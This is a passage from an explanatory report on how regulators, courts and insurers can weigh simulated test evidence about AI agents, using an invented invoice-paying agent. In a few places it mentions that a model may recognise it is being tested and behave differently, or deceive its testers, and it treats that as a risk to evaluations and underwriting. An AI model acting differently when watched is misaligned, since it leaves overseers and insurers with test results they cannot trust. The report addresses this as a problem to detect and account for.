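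Waymo has an interest in these results, and Swiss Re, a reinsurer, produced its study with Waymo. The IIHS has less reason to favour the company. Its overall reduction is smaller, mainly because it includes minor crashes. It found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. But it had to use the mileage that Waymo chose to disclose, since companies don't have to report it. Its researchers also judged from written descriptions whether a person would have reported each crash. Results by city ranged from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where Waymo's cars had driven few miles. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

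American insurers haven't accepted Waymo's crash record as a basis for different prices. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, the mutual insurers' association, still wants reliable data on how often losses occur, what causes them and how much repairs cost. This is reasonable, since a driverless car's sensors make even a minor collision expensive.

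Jang's work shows how an insurer might use a record like this when a fleet moves to a new city or changes its software. Actuaries combine a city's own crash rate with the average for all cities:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Z is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the insurer gives to the city's own record; the rest goes to the average across cities. From 648 reported crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, Jang calculated values of Z between 0.12 and 0.46. The average is 5.6 crashes per million miles, most of them minor. If one city recorded 8 per million miles, the insurer would estimate 5.9 with the lowest Z and 6.7 with the highest. Even with 116 million miles of data, more than half the weight stays on the average. A city with no record has a Z of zero, and each software release makes earlier miles count for less, because the insurer is then covering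 a different driver.

### What AI laws require

None of the main laws on advanced AI has rules on simulators like those for vehicles. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods. Its code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists simulations as one acceptable method, along with red teaming and sets of test questions. Under the code, evaluations must be rigorous, meaning internally valid, externally valid and reproducible.

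The code's closest equivalent to a standard for simulation is external validity, which means that results from the test environment are a fair guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Under the code, developers should also reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers. But the code sets no limit on how far simulated results may differ from real ones, and it doesn't require developers to compare the two before relying on a result. The vehicle rules require a manufacturer to validate the simulator itself, whereas an AI developer could satisfy much of the code by documenting its tests carefully, even if its simulator had never made a correct forecast.

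California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and summarise those assessments when they release a new model. They must also say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

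SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The example agent's $50 million fraud is far too small to count. The law also doesn't define an adequate assessment. It does require developers to explain how they use national and international standards, so if a standards body wrote an AI version of V&V 40, developers would have to say publicly whether they followed it.

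### The device method applied to AI

Without such a standard, a regulator could borrow the device method. The table applies it to two claims. The first is about the example agent's duplicate payments. The second is the objective in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, which is that a model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

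| Step | Modest claim | Catastrophic claim |
|---|---|---|
| Question | May the agent pay routine invoices for a month without a person approving each one? | May the developer release the model to the public? |
| Simulation's influence | Moderate, since payment records will soon replace it | Very high, since there are no real events to count |
| Harm if the answer is wrong | About $415,000 if the forecast is five times too low | At least 1,000 deaths |
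| Proof in proportion | The simulator reproduces a known failure rate on similar invoices | The simulator's results match real outcomes for extreme events |
| Can the developer supply it? | Yes | No |

For the modest claim, the developer sets its targets before running any tests. It might require the simulator to reproduce the previous version's real rate of duplicate payments to within a factor of 1.5, and the grader to find 95 per cent of the duplicates in a sample that an accountant has checked. The first target is realistic, because OpenAI's simulations have achieved about that accuracy for common failures in ChatGPT. The equivalent of a track test is to run the agent on the real accounting software with a dummy bank account, and the equivalent of a road test is the month of real payments. If the agent does badly in that month, the company loses some money and can put a person back in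 charge of approvals.

The claim about catastrophic risk fails at validation because there is nothing to compare the simulation with. By the rule of three, ten years of use without a mass-casualty event would show only that the chance of one is below about 30 per cent a year. Showing that it is below one in ten million a year would take 30 million years of use without such an event.

A developer could instead validate the stages that lead to a catastrophe. Researchers can measure whether volunteers with access to the model do better at a difficult laboratory task than volunteers with only a search engine. They can also measure how often safeguards stop known attacks. These are real measurements and the best available substitute for a track test, but nobody can test the whole sequence through to a catastrophe. Errors at each stage also multiply. If a route to disaster has four stages and analysts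 know the probability of each only to within a factor of ten, the combined estimate could be 10,000 times too low, so a calculated risk of one in ten million a year might really be one in 1,000.

The developer would also have to show that the tests apply to real use. The test volunteers are not determined terrorists, and the device method has no step for dealing with a product that may recognise when it is being tested.

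When a device simulation falls short, the maker can improve it, use it to answer a narrower question, or add other evidence and rely on it less. Improving the simulator won't help much with the catastrophic claim, but the other two options might. The developer could narrow the question by releasing the model only to vetted customers. It could also rely more on barriers that work however the model behaves, like the bank's daily limit on the example agent. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can refuse to supply dangerous sequences, and inspectors can test that barrier by trying to order them.

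Florida accepts hurricane models whose estimates of the rarest losses are extrapolations, but an AI regulator has reason to be stricter. Accepting a developer's estimate may allow the disaster to happen, whereas a hurricane model has no effect on whether a hurricane occurs. A standard nobody can meet need not amount to a ban, because the regulator may still permit a release if the benefits are large or rival models already carry the same risk. It should then record that the decision rests on that judgement, and that the simulation didn't establish the one-in-ten-million figure. Simulation is much more useful as a reason to refuse a release than as a reason to permit one. If the model helps a simulated attacker through every stage, the regulator has good grounds to delay the release, even if the simulator is too crude to show how often this would happen in real use.

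## When courts accept simulated evidence

Regulators can tell a manufacturer in advance how good its simulator must be, but a court usually first sees a simulation after someone has suffered a loss. The judge decides whether the jury may hear the evidence, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. These decisions don't settle whether the company took reasonable care when it relied on the simulation before release. A judge might admit the results of the example agent's million simulated tasks, and the jury might believe every figure but still find the developer careless for releasing the agent on that evidence.

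### The American test for expert evidence

In American federal courts an expert normally presents a simulation, so the rules on expert testimony apply. The Supreme Court set out the main test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. It made trial judges responsible for keeping out unreliable scientific testimony, and suggested that they consider:

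- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so;
- whether other experts have reviewed it;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether there are standards for using it;
- whether specialists in the field generally accept it.

No single factor is decisive. Even sound evidence must fit the question in dispute. Some states still use an older test based only on whether the method is generally accepted.

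Federal Rule of Evidence 702, as amended, requires the party offering an expert to show that it is "more likely than not" that the expertise will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case (text reproduced in Trial Magazine, 2025).

The amendment took effect on December 1, 2023, after six years of work (Capra, 2024, *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*). The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, explains that many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of how much weight the evidence deserved and leaving them to the jury. If the agent's developer has never compared its simulator with real payments, it can no longer reply that the jury will take the omission into account, because the judge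 must first find that the method is probably reliable.

Under the committee's note to the amendment, forensic experts should also avoid claiming complete certainty when their method is subjective. According to a legal analysis published by JD Supra, this implies a duty to disclose the method's error rate. That goes a little further than the quoted note, but an expert who can't give an error rate will have trouble meeting the *Daubert* standard anyway.

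English civil courts have no equivalent screening hearing. A judge sitting alone usually hears the expert and then decides how much weight to give the evidence.

### Simulations and animations

A simulation calculates a result from data and equations, and a party offers that result as proof, whereas an animation illustrates what a witness has already said. JD Supra's article *Using Computer-Generated Animation and Simulation Evidence at Trial* cites several courts that draw this line, including Pennsylvania's Supreme Court in *Commonwealth v. Serge* (2006). Prosecutors had shown an animation of their experts' account of how a former police officer shot his wife. The court upheld its use because it accurately depicted the experts' opinions and had no sound, facial expressions or other dramatic touches. The trial judge had also told the jury that it was only an illustration. Because the animation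 only illustrated the experts' opinions, it didn't have to pass the test for scientific evidence.

*How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts* (Glover, Patel and Yu, 2025) explains that Federal Rule 107, in force since December 2024, sets standards for illustrative aids. Under the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, such an aid isn't evidence, and jurors can't have it during deliberations unless all parties consent or the judge finds good cause. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *A Picture's Worth a Thousand Words* lists computer simulations among these aids, so calling something a simulation doesn't settle whether it is evidence. A video that reconstructs from the logs how the example agent paid a fraudster would be an aid illustrating an engineer's testimony, while the count of 20 duplicate payments in a million tasks would be evidence and would have to meet Rule 702.

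Massachusetts' highest court upheld the use of a computer simulation in *Commercial Union Insurance v. Boston Edison* (1992). The parties disputed whether the utility had overcharged for steam supplied to an office building. An expert estimated how much steam the building should have used by running a program that simulated its energy consumption. The court set three conditions for such evidence. The computer must work properly, the inputs and equations must be sufficiently complete and accurate (and the other side must receive them in time to challenge them), and the relevant experts must generally accept the program.

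In *State v. Sipin* (2005), a Washington appeals court overturned a vehicular homicide conviction because of a simulation. Two men had been in the car, and the question was which had been driving. The prosecution's expert used a program called PC-Crash to calculate how their bodies had moved. Specialists accepted the program for modelling how vehicles move, but the court found that it was not generally accepted for predicting where occupants would go in a crash with several impacts.

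The *Sipin* decision is the more useful warning for AI developers. A simulator that has correctly predicted duplicate payments for years would still be open to the same objection if its owner used it to show that the agent resists fraud.

### The unfinished rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 clearly covers an expert who relies on an AI system, but it may not cover AI output that a party submits directly or through a witness who merely "pressed the button", as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules put it. The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to such output.

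According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, and took public comments from August 2025 to February 2026. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" evidence was too broad. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. It prepared a revised draft limited to artificial intelligence, which would need another round of public comment.

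Proposed Rule 707 has no legal force. It isn't among the proposals in U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), which are open for comment until February 2027, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says it can't take effect for more than three years. The Advisory Committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needs the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The legal news service Law360 describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

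The revised draft is still a good guide to what a careful judge might ask. The party offering AI evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. The draft note suggests that judges consider:

- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case;
- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output;
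- whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it;
- whether the opposing party has had access to it and enough information about how it works.

The judge should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it. But the draft lets a party overcome this problem by using an expert and validation studies to show a low error rate. That is sensible for language models, since many developers could measure how often a model's answers are wrong even though few could explain an individual answer.

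*Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises a different proposal, by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt. He would treat statements by an AI system like hearsay, with exceptions for those that deserve to be admitted. Under the hearsay rule, witnesses generally can't repeat in court what another person told them. The committee doubts that the existing rule applies to AI, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

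The difference could matter for the example agent. If the agent pays an invoice twice in a simulation, an engineer can describe that action from the logs. But if another AI model graded the million tasks, its finding that only 20 involved duplicate payments is closer to an expert opinion. The committee drafted Rule 707 with witnesses in mind like an engineer who just reads out the total. The developer would do better to call someone who has checked the grader's work.

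### The developer's simulation in court

Suppose a customer of the example agent loses money and sues the developer, which offers its million simulated tasks in defence. Its expert should be able to give the other side everything needed to rerun the test:

- the exact model version, instructions, tools and safeguards;
- the simulated invoices, and how the developer chose them;
- the simulator's code and settings;
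- the grader and its instructions;
- the full results, including any runs the developer discarded.

Old model versions are the hardest of these to keep, especially if the agent ran on another company's model and that company has withdrawn it. The original logs still help in that case, but the other side can't test what the agent would have done with different invoices.

The two counts don't have to match exactly, because chance alone changes the count from run to run. If the first million tasks produced 20 duplicate payments, anything from about 9 to 35 in the second million would be consistent with an unchanged rate. A count of 60 would suggest that the setup had changed or that the developer had left something out.

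The "error rate" in *Daubert* is that of the expert's method, which here means how far simulated figures tend to be from the truth. It is different from the agent's failure rate of 2 duplicate payments per 100,000 tasks. If the simulator gave 2 per 100,000 for the previous version and the company's accounts showed 3, the expert can disclose that the last forecast was too low by a third. The error rate for the $50 million fraud is unknown, because nobody has compared a forecast with a record of real cases. A judge could reasonably admit the simulation as evidence about duplicate payments and exclude it as evidence about fraud.

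The remaining requirement is a link to the harm at issue, and an average failure rate often doesn't provide one:

| Question in the case | What a simulation can add |
|---|---|
| Did the agent pay this invoice twice? | Almost nothing, since the payment records show it |
| Did a particular flaw cause the second payment? | Replays of the same task with and without the flaw |
| Would a different design have been safer? | Both designs run on the same tasks |
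| Did the developer know of the danger? | The results it had before release, and their dates |

Replays can provide fairly direct evidence of cause. Suppose the customer blames faulty code that resends a payment after a timeout. Its expert restores the task to the moment before the timeout and runs it 1,000 times with the faulty code and 1,000 times without. The agent pays twice in 300 of the first set and 100 of the second. If the flaw never prevents a duplicate payment, the chance that it caused this one is:

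(300 − 100) ÷ 300 = 67%

A claimant in a civil case has to show that the flaw more likely than not caused the harm, so on this evidence alone the flaw would have to more than double the rate. A federal appeals court applied the same reasoning in 1995, when *Daubert* returned to it. The court required the families' experts to show that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects, but they couldn't.

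After the judge admits the replays, the developer can still argue that they deserve little weight. It might show that the expert reconstructed the accounting software's response from memory, or that the agent behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. Jurors may also trust a computer's result too much. When a party presents AI evidence without an expert, the draft note to Rule 707 advises judges to consider warning jurors that the evidence can be wrong.

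### Pre-release tests as proof of care or knowledge

Ford's crash tests are the classic example of a manufacturer's own results being used against it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld damages for a boy who was severely burned when a Pinto's fuel tank ruptured in a rear-end collision. Ford's tests had shown that the tank was vulnerable, and changes costing a few dollars per car would have made it safer. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million.

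An AI developer's simulation could have the same effect. American courts often judge care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the losses it would prevent. The example agent's duplicate payments are expected to cause $1 million of losses. If a check that matches invoice numbers would prevent nine-tenths of those losses, it would save $900,000 and cost $50,000 a year. A developer that saw the 20 failures and left out the check would struggle to defend that choice.

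In the case of the $50 million fraud, the developer's tests showed no failures it could have acted on. But a million clean runs are consistent with as many as 30 frauds a year, so they are a weak reason for not recommending a daily payment limit.

Tests can also help the developer. Dated test records show which dangers it looked for and what it fixed. In many states a claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design existed, and a simulation can show what that alternative would have cost. For example, if a person had to approve every invoice, late payments might cost customers more than the duplicates did.

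American courts have long expected manufacturers to know what an expert in their field would know and to test their products accordingly. A federal appeals court said so in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case. It would therefore be a mistake for developers to conclude that they are legally safer not testing. They still have an incentive, however, to look only for failures that are cheap to fix.

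How a customer can seek compensation depends on the type of loss. In many states, a business that loses only money because of a defective product has to rely mainly on its contract, so the developer's statements about its tests become important. If the developer promises in the contract "at most 3 duplicate payments per 100,000 tasks", the customer has a much simpler claim than if the developer promises reasonable care.

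### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it makes manufacturers liable for defects even without proof that they were careless. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

The company that uses the example agent couldn't claim under the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss of data that isn't used for work. A purely financial loss doesn't count. But if the same developer sold an agent that ordered medicines, and the agent ordered the wrong dose, an injured patient could claim.

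The patient first has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include simulation records, while protecting the developer's trade secrets. The order has to be necessary and proportionate.

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier through presumptions that the manufacturer can rebut:

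| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
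| The case is excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption will probably matter most for AI. To rebut it, the developer might replay the patient's order and show that the agent gets the dose right every time unless the pharmacy's database contains an error. That would be stronger evidence than a low average failure rate, since a product that is safe for most patients can still be defective in one patient's circumstances.

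A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997, under the earlier directive, that this standard is objective and depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, not on what the manufacturer knew or what its industry usually did. Published simulation methods therefore narrow the defence. If replaying past orders would have revealed the dosing error, the developer can't use the defence on the ground that it never ran the replay.

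It is less clear how a court would treat a failure that occurs once in 100 million orders and that only a very large test could have found. The directive contains no explicit exception for cost. Member states may keep existing rules that remove this defence, or introduce new ones for particular types of product.

### Misstating test results to an insurer

An insurer that relied on simulated evidence may argue after a loss that the policyholder misdescribed that evidence. The closest precedent so far concerns security controls. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company's application said it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers said the company used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides soon agreed to rescind the policy, which meant treating it as if it had never existed.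 American law varies by state, but an insurer can generally rescind a policy if a false statement was material to its decision to issue it.

The UK's Insurance Act 2015 imposes a wider duty on businesses that buy insurance, which must make a "fair presentation of the risk". They must disclose every material circumstance they know or ought to know, or at least enough to prompt a prudent insurer to ask questions. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision whether to take the risk and on what terms. The presentation must also be reasonably clear, so a company couldn't satisfy the duty by handing over a million transcripts with the worst ones buried among them.

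Under the Act, a statement of fact, such as "The agent made 20 duplicate payments in 1 million simulated tasks", has to be substantially correct. An expectation, such as "We expect at most 3 per 100,000 next year", only has to be made in good faith. An insurer that wants protection against an honest but wrong forecast therefore needs a term in the policy.

Suppose the company using the example agent reports the run with 20 failures but leaves out a second run of the same size with 60. Together they give a rate of 4 per 100,000, twice the reported rate. If the insurer shows that it would have charged double, it can reduce each claim in proportion:

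payment = claim × (premium charged ÷ premium it would have charged)

The insurer would pay $400,000 of an $800,000 claim. If it would have refused the policy, it can reject every claim but must return the premium. If the company left out the second run deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can reject every claim and keep the premium.

A company may not know about the second run if only the developer saw it. Under the Act, the company is expected to know what a reasonable search would have revealed, and that search can extend to information that other people hold. It is an open question whether a customer has to ask its AI supplier for unpublished test results. Asking in writing would be a simple precaution, and the reply would help show who was responsible for any omission.

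### Proving that an exclusion applies

The policyholder normally has to prove that its loss falls within the policy, and the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. Merck's insurers failed to prove this after the NotPetya malware cost the drug company about $1.4 billion. They relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" because Western governments had blamed Russia's armed forces for the attack. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court held that the exclusion didn't cover a cyberattack on a company far from any military conflict. Merck and its remaining insurers settled the following year.

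An exclusion for losses "arising out of" generative AI will cause similar arguments. Suppose the accounting software times out, the example agent pays an invoice twice, and the insurer refuses the claim. The company could replay the task with a simple payment script in place of the agent. If the script also pays twice nearly every time, the company can argue that the software caused the loss. If the script pays once, the insurer has good evidence that the agent's decision contributed to the loss.

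Even a clear result may not decide the case. Many American courts read "arising out of" broadly, so a loose connection is enough, though they also tend to read exclusions narrowly. English courts have generally held that if a covered cause and an excluded cause together produce a loss, the insurer doesn't have to pay. The company could then lose even after proving that the software was half to blame.

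## How an insurer can decide what to accept and on what terms

An insurer can accept simulated evidence in part. If the evidence is flawed, the insurer can charge more, pay less, exclude some losses or refuse the policy, and the right response depends on the flaw.

### Six checks in order

| Check | The example agent passes if | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim specific? | The developer names the failure, rate, version, setting and period | Refuse until the developer restates the claim |
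| Is the simulation representative? | Its invoices and software resemble the company's | Exclude the missing situations, such as payroll |
| Has it forecast real outcomes? | It reproduced an earlier version's rate of duplicate payments to within a factor of 1.5 | Raise the price and shorten the policy |
| Can the agent tell that it is being tested? | Real and simulated tasks look alike to a detector, and failure rates match | Raise the price for ordinary failures and ignore clean runs for severe ones |
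| Has an independent party checked the evidence? | An assessor chosen by the insurer has rerun a sample | Lower the limit |
| Is the remaining loss bounded? | A control outside the agent, such as the bank's daily limit, caps each loss | Exclude the unbounded loss, or refuse the policy if nobody can separate it from the rest |

Checking that a claim is specific before commissioning an independent assessment saves money. An underwriter can see in minutes whether the claim includes a version and a period, while an assessment may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an assessor can do little with a claim too vague to test. Until the assessment is done, though, the insurer has only the developer's word that the simulation is representative and accurate.

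A higher premium can make up for possible error in a forecast if the insurer can estimate how large that error might be. If nobody independent has seen the records, the size of the error is unknown, and a lower coverage limit protects the insurer better than a guessed surcharge.

Raising the price can also drive away the safer customers. Suppose two companies report the same simulated failure rate, but one will lose $0.2 million a year and the other $5 million. An insurer that can't tell them apart might charge each the average, $2.6 million before expenses. If the companies know their own records, the safer one declines and the other buys, so the insurer collects $2.6 million and pays out $5 million. Trout and colleagues warn that an insurer that selects risks poorly ends up with customers who know they are getting a bargain. An insurer therefore does better to ask for payment records first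 and raise the price only if the company can't supply them.

Some insurers already refuse to cover AI systems they can't inspect. AXA XL's generative AI addition to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not companies that use outside services such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that an underwriter can verify training data and governance when the customer controls the model. The company using the example agent would probably not qualify if the agent runs on another firm's model.

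### Contract terms that limit reliance

Even good evidence describes only one system at one time, so the policy should name the version that the developer tested, along with its instructions, tools and safeguards. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, has suggested which changes should trigger a new assessment in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. They include changes to the model, its permissions, the sums it can move, the point at which a person must approve an action, and the methods attackers use.

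AIUC generally prefers to repeat only the tests that a change affects, if the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. If the example agent's company changed its accounting software, it would rerun the tests involving timeouts and duplicate invoices. A new underlying model could affect everything, so the developer would have to repeat the whole simulation.

The policy also needs a term for the period before the new results arrive. It might continue cover for 30 days at a reduced limit, because stopping cover after every change would give the company a reason to delay security updates.

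Usage reports let an insurer keep the premium in line with the risk. If the agent handles 15 million tasks instead of 10 million, its expected ordinary losses rise by half. Trout and colleagues want model providers and cloud companies to report usage directly, along with the model version, the actions the agent takes and how often its human approval steps operate. These reports could also show that an agent bought to pay invoices has started to handle payroll.

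Test results need expiry dates because attackers' methods change even if the agent doesn't. For a one-year policy, the insurer might accept each set of results for three months and lower the coverage limit if no new set arrives by then.

Exclusions for failures at a shared provider are harder to write. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses from failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), outages and systemic defects. For the example agent, this could exclude much of what the company wants to insure, since a duplicate payment may well begin with a mistake by the model. Trout and colleagues also concede that, without proper logs, it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a mistake in how the company set it up. A narrower exclusion could apply only when a provider's faulty update or outage harms many customers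 at once, so the insurer would still cover isolated mistakes.

An aggregation clause determines when several losses count as one. Suppose the insured company must bear the first $10,000 of each loss, and a single software fault causes 200 duplicate payments of $5,000. The insurer pays nothing if these count as 200 losses, but $990,000 if they count as one. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They suggest that AI policies specify, for example, whether similar errors caused by one bad dataset are a single loss.

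### What a payout cap leaves unknown

With a cap on each loss, the insurer knows the most it can pay for one loss, but not how often it will have to pay. A million clean runs are consistent with up to 30 frauds a year, so with a cap of $10 million per loss, the insurer could have to pay $300 million a year.

A yearly cap of $10 million limits the total as well, but the price still depends on frequency. If frauds are independent and happen λ times a year on average, and each would use up the whole cap, then:

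expected payment = (1 − e^−λ) × $10 million

| True rate of severe failure | Frauds a year (λ) | Chance of at least one | Expected payment a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion tasks | 0.01 | 1% | $0.1 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 10% | $1 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% | $6.3 million |
| 3 in 1 million | 30 | Almost 100% | $10 million |

The million clean runs are compatible with every row, though only just with the last. A fair price before expenses could therefore be anywhere from $0.1 million to $10 million, and no company would pay $10 million for cover that pays out at most that amount. The cap prevents this one policy from ruining the insurer, but the evidence about frequency is still too weak to set a price. Even with the cap, the insurer would owe $1 billion if 100 companies had the same cover and one cause struck them all.

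### The example agent's underwriting file

The insurer's file for 2027 combines test results, contract terms and assumptions. Every figure for the agent is invented, but the table marks the ones a real underwriter would also have to assume or estimate.

| Entry | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version 4, with its safeguards on, paying approved suppliers through one accounting package | Contract |
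| Use | 10 million tasks | Assumed, then corrected from usage reports |
| Duplicate payments | 2 per 100,000 tasks | Simulation: 20 in 1 million |
| Cost of each | $5,000 | Assumed |
| Error in the simulated rate | Up to a factor of 1.5 either way | Assumed until an assessor compares the simulator with past payments |
| Expected ordinary loss | $0.67 million to $1.5 million | Calculated |
| Cost of tests and assessment | $50,000 | Assumed |
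| Commission and similar expenses | 25% of the premium | Assumed |
| Profit | 10% of the premium | Assumed |
| Failures of a shared provider | Excluded, with no extra charge for accumulation risk | Contract |
| Most the insurer pays in the year | $10 million | Contract |

The premium for ordinary failures is:

premium = (expected loss + $50,000) ÷ (1 − 0.25 − 0.10)

This gives a range of $1.1 million to $2.4 million, with a central estimate of $1.6 million. With an unchecked simulator that could be wrong by a factor of five, the range would be $0.4 million to $7.8 million. Both ranges leave out the sampling error in a count of 20.

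The insurer could start at $2.4 million, or about 24 cents a task, and agree to refund part of the premium if the first few months of payment records support a lower rate. The company may not need all of this cover. If it loses about $1 million to duplicate payments every year, paying an insurer $1.6 million to return that money makes little sense. It could bear the first $1 million of losses each year itself and insure only against losses above that, in case the forecast is too low.

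The main policy excludes losses that occur when a fraudster takes control of the agent, such as the $50 million fraud. The insurer offers to cover these losses in a separate section if the bank's $100,000 daily limit is in force and has been tested.

| Entry | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 in 10 million tasks, or one a year | Assumed: the higher of two teams' estimates |
| Cost of each fraud | $100,000 | Bank limit; assumes the company notices the same day |
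| Expected loss | $100,000 a year | Calculated |
| Premium for this section | About $154,000 | Calculated with the same expense and profit rates |
| Most the insurer pays for fraud in the year | $500,000, within the $10 million cap | Assumed |

The fraud cap is enough to cover five one-day frauds, or one that goes unnoticed for five days. The frequency is very uncertain, but even at 30 frauds a year the insurer would pay $500,000 instead of $3 million. The two sections together cost between $1.3 million and $2.5 million.

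Without the bank's limit, the insurer refuses the fraud section and the company keeps the $50 million risk. The company should also check its other policies for AI exclusions. Most brokers' clients haven't done this, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*.

### Will insurers make AI safer?

An insurer that based its price on good tests would reward a company for making its agent safer. Some legal scholars call this "regulation by insurance" and disagree about how often it happens.

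Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will price many AI risks accurately or do much to reduce them. They base this on cyber insurance, where insurers lacked data because victims hid many attacks, and the data they did have went out of date as attackers changed their methods. Insurers also lacked good evidence about which precautions worked. They relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, partly because brokers and customers resisted anything more intrusive. They set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, which gave customers little reward for better security.

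Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers may reduce a customer's liability without reducing harm. After cyberattacks, some insurers supplied lawyers who kept investigation findings out of later lawsuits. An AI insurer could similarly favour safeguards that would impress a court over more effective ones.

An uninsured company using the example agent would install the $50,000 check on invoice numbers because it saves $900,000 a year. If the company has full cover and its premium depends only on the number of tasks, the insurer gets those savings and the company has no financial reason to install the check. Economists call this moral hazard. The company has a strong reason to install the check if the insurer then retests the agent and lowers the central premium from $1.6 million to about $0.2 million.

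Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that even crude premiums rise with use and so discourage excessive risk. This is true, but a charge per task discourages using a safe agent as much as using a dangerous one. The stronger reply is that insurers can now test AI systems cheaply, and that cyber insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously and require controls such as multi-factor authentication.

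The record of cyber insurance gives both sides some support. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70 per cent over four years among insured companies, compared with 250 per cent across the economy. That could mean that insurers made their customers safer, that careful companies were more likely to buy insurance, or that insurers turned careless ones away. Selecting careful customers is profitable, but it doesn't make anyone safer unless the rejected companies improve to get cover.

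In the longer article of December 2025, Trout sets out conditions under which insurance is likely to reduce harm. The market for specialist AI policies meets few of them:

| Condition that favours harm reduction | Specialist AI insurance in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The insurer specialises in the industry, or its customers own it | Several specialists; a customer-owned insurer for AI developers is still a proposal |
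| Policies are large enough to justify close attention | Limits reach about $50 million; industry contacts told Trout that attention rises sharply above about $100 million |
| The insurer covers catastrophic losses | Policies mainly cover errors, data leaks and lawsuits |
| The law assigns liability clearly, preferably without proof of fault | Much American liability still depends on negligence and contracts |
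| The risk changes slowly enough for precautions to last | Models and attacks change within months |

Trout thinks insurers could do the most good with catastrophic risks, because the huge possible loss would force them to build models and inspect customers. But Trout also expects insurers to exclude such risks unless AI developers form a mutual or governments intervene. So the two sides predict much the same outcome for catastrophes in an ordinary market. Trout's evidence that insurers can price the risks they knowingly cover is also weaker than it appears, because it includes the disputed claim about nuclear premiums.

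Both sides want rules that make companies disclose more about AI risks and incidents. Little data is available on the companies most likely to buy policies like the example agent's. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that deploy AI barely appear.

Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts apply less to ordinary failures such as duplicate payments, which an insurer could count in the customer's accounts. CSIS accepts much of their criticism but concludes that cyber insurers failed because they never had shared incident data, common standards or good ways to inspect customers. On that view, AI insurers could do better if someone built those things first.

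### AIUC-1 and its conflicts of interest

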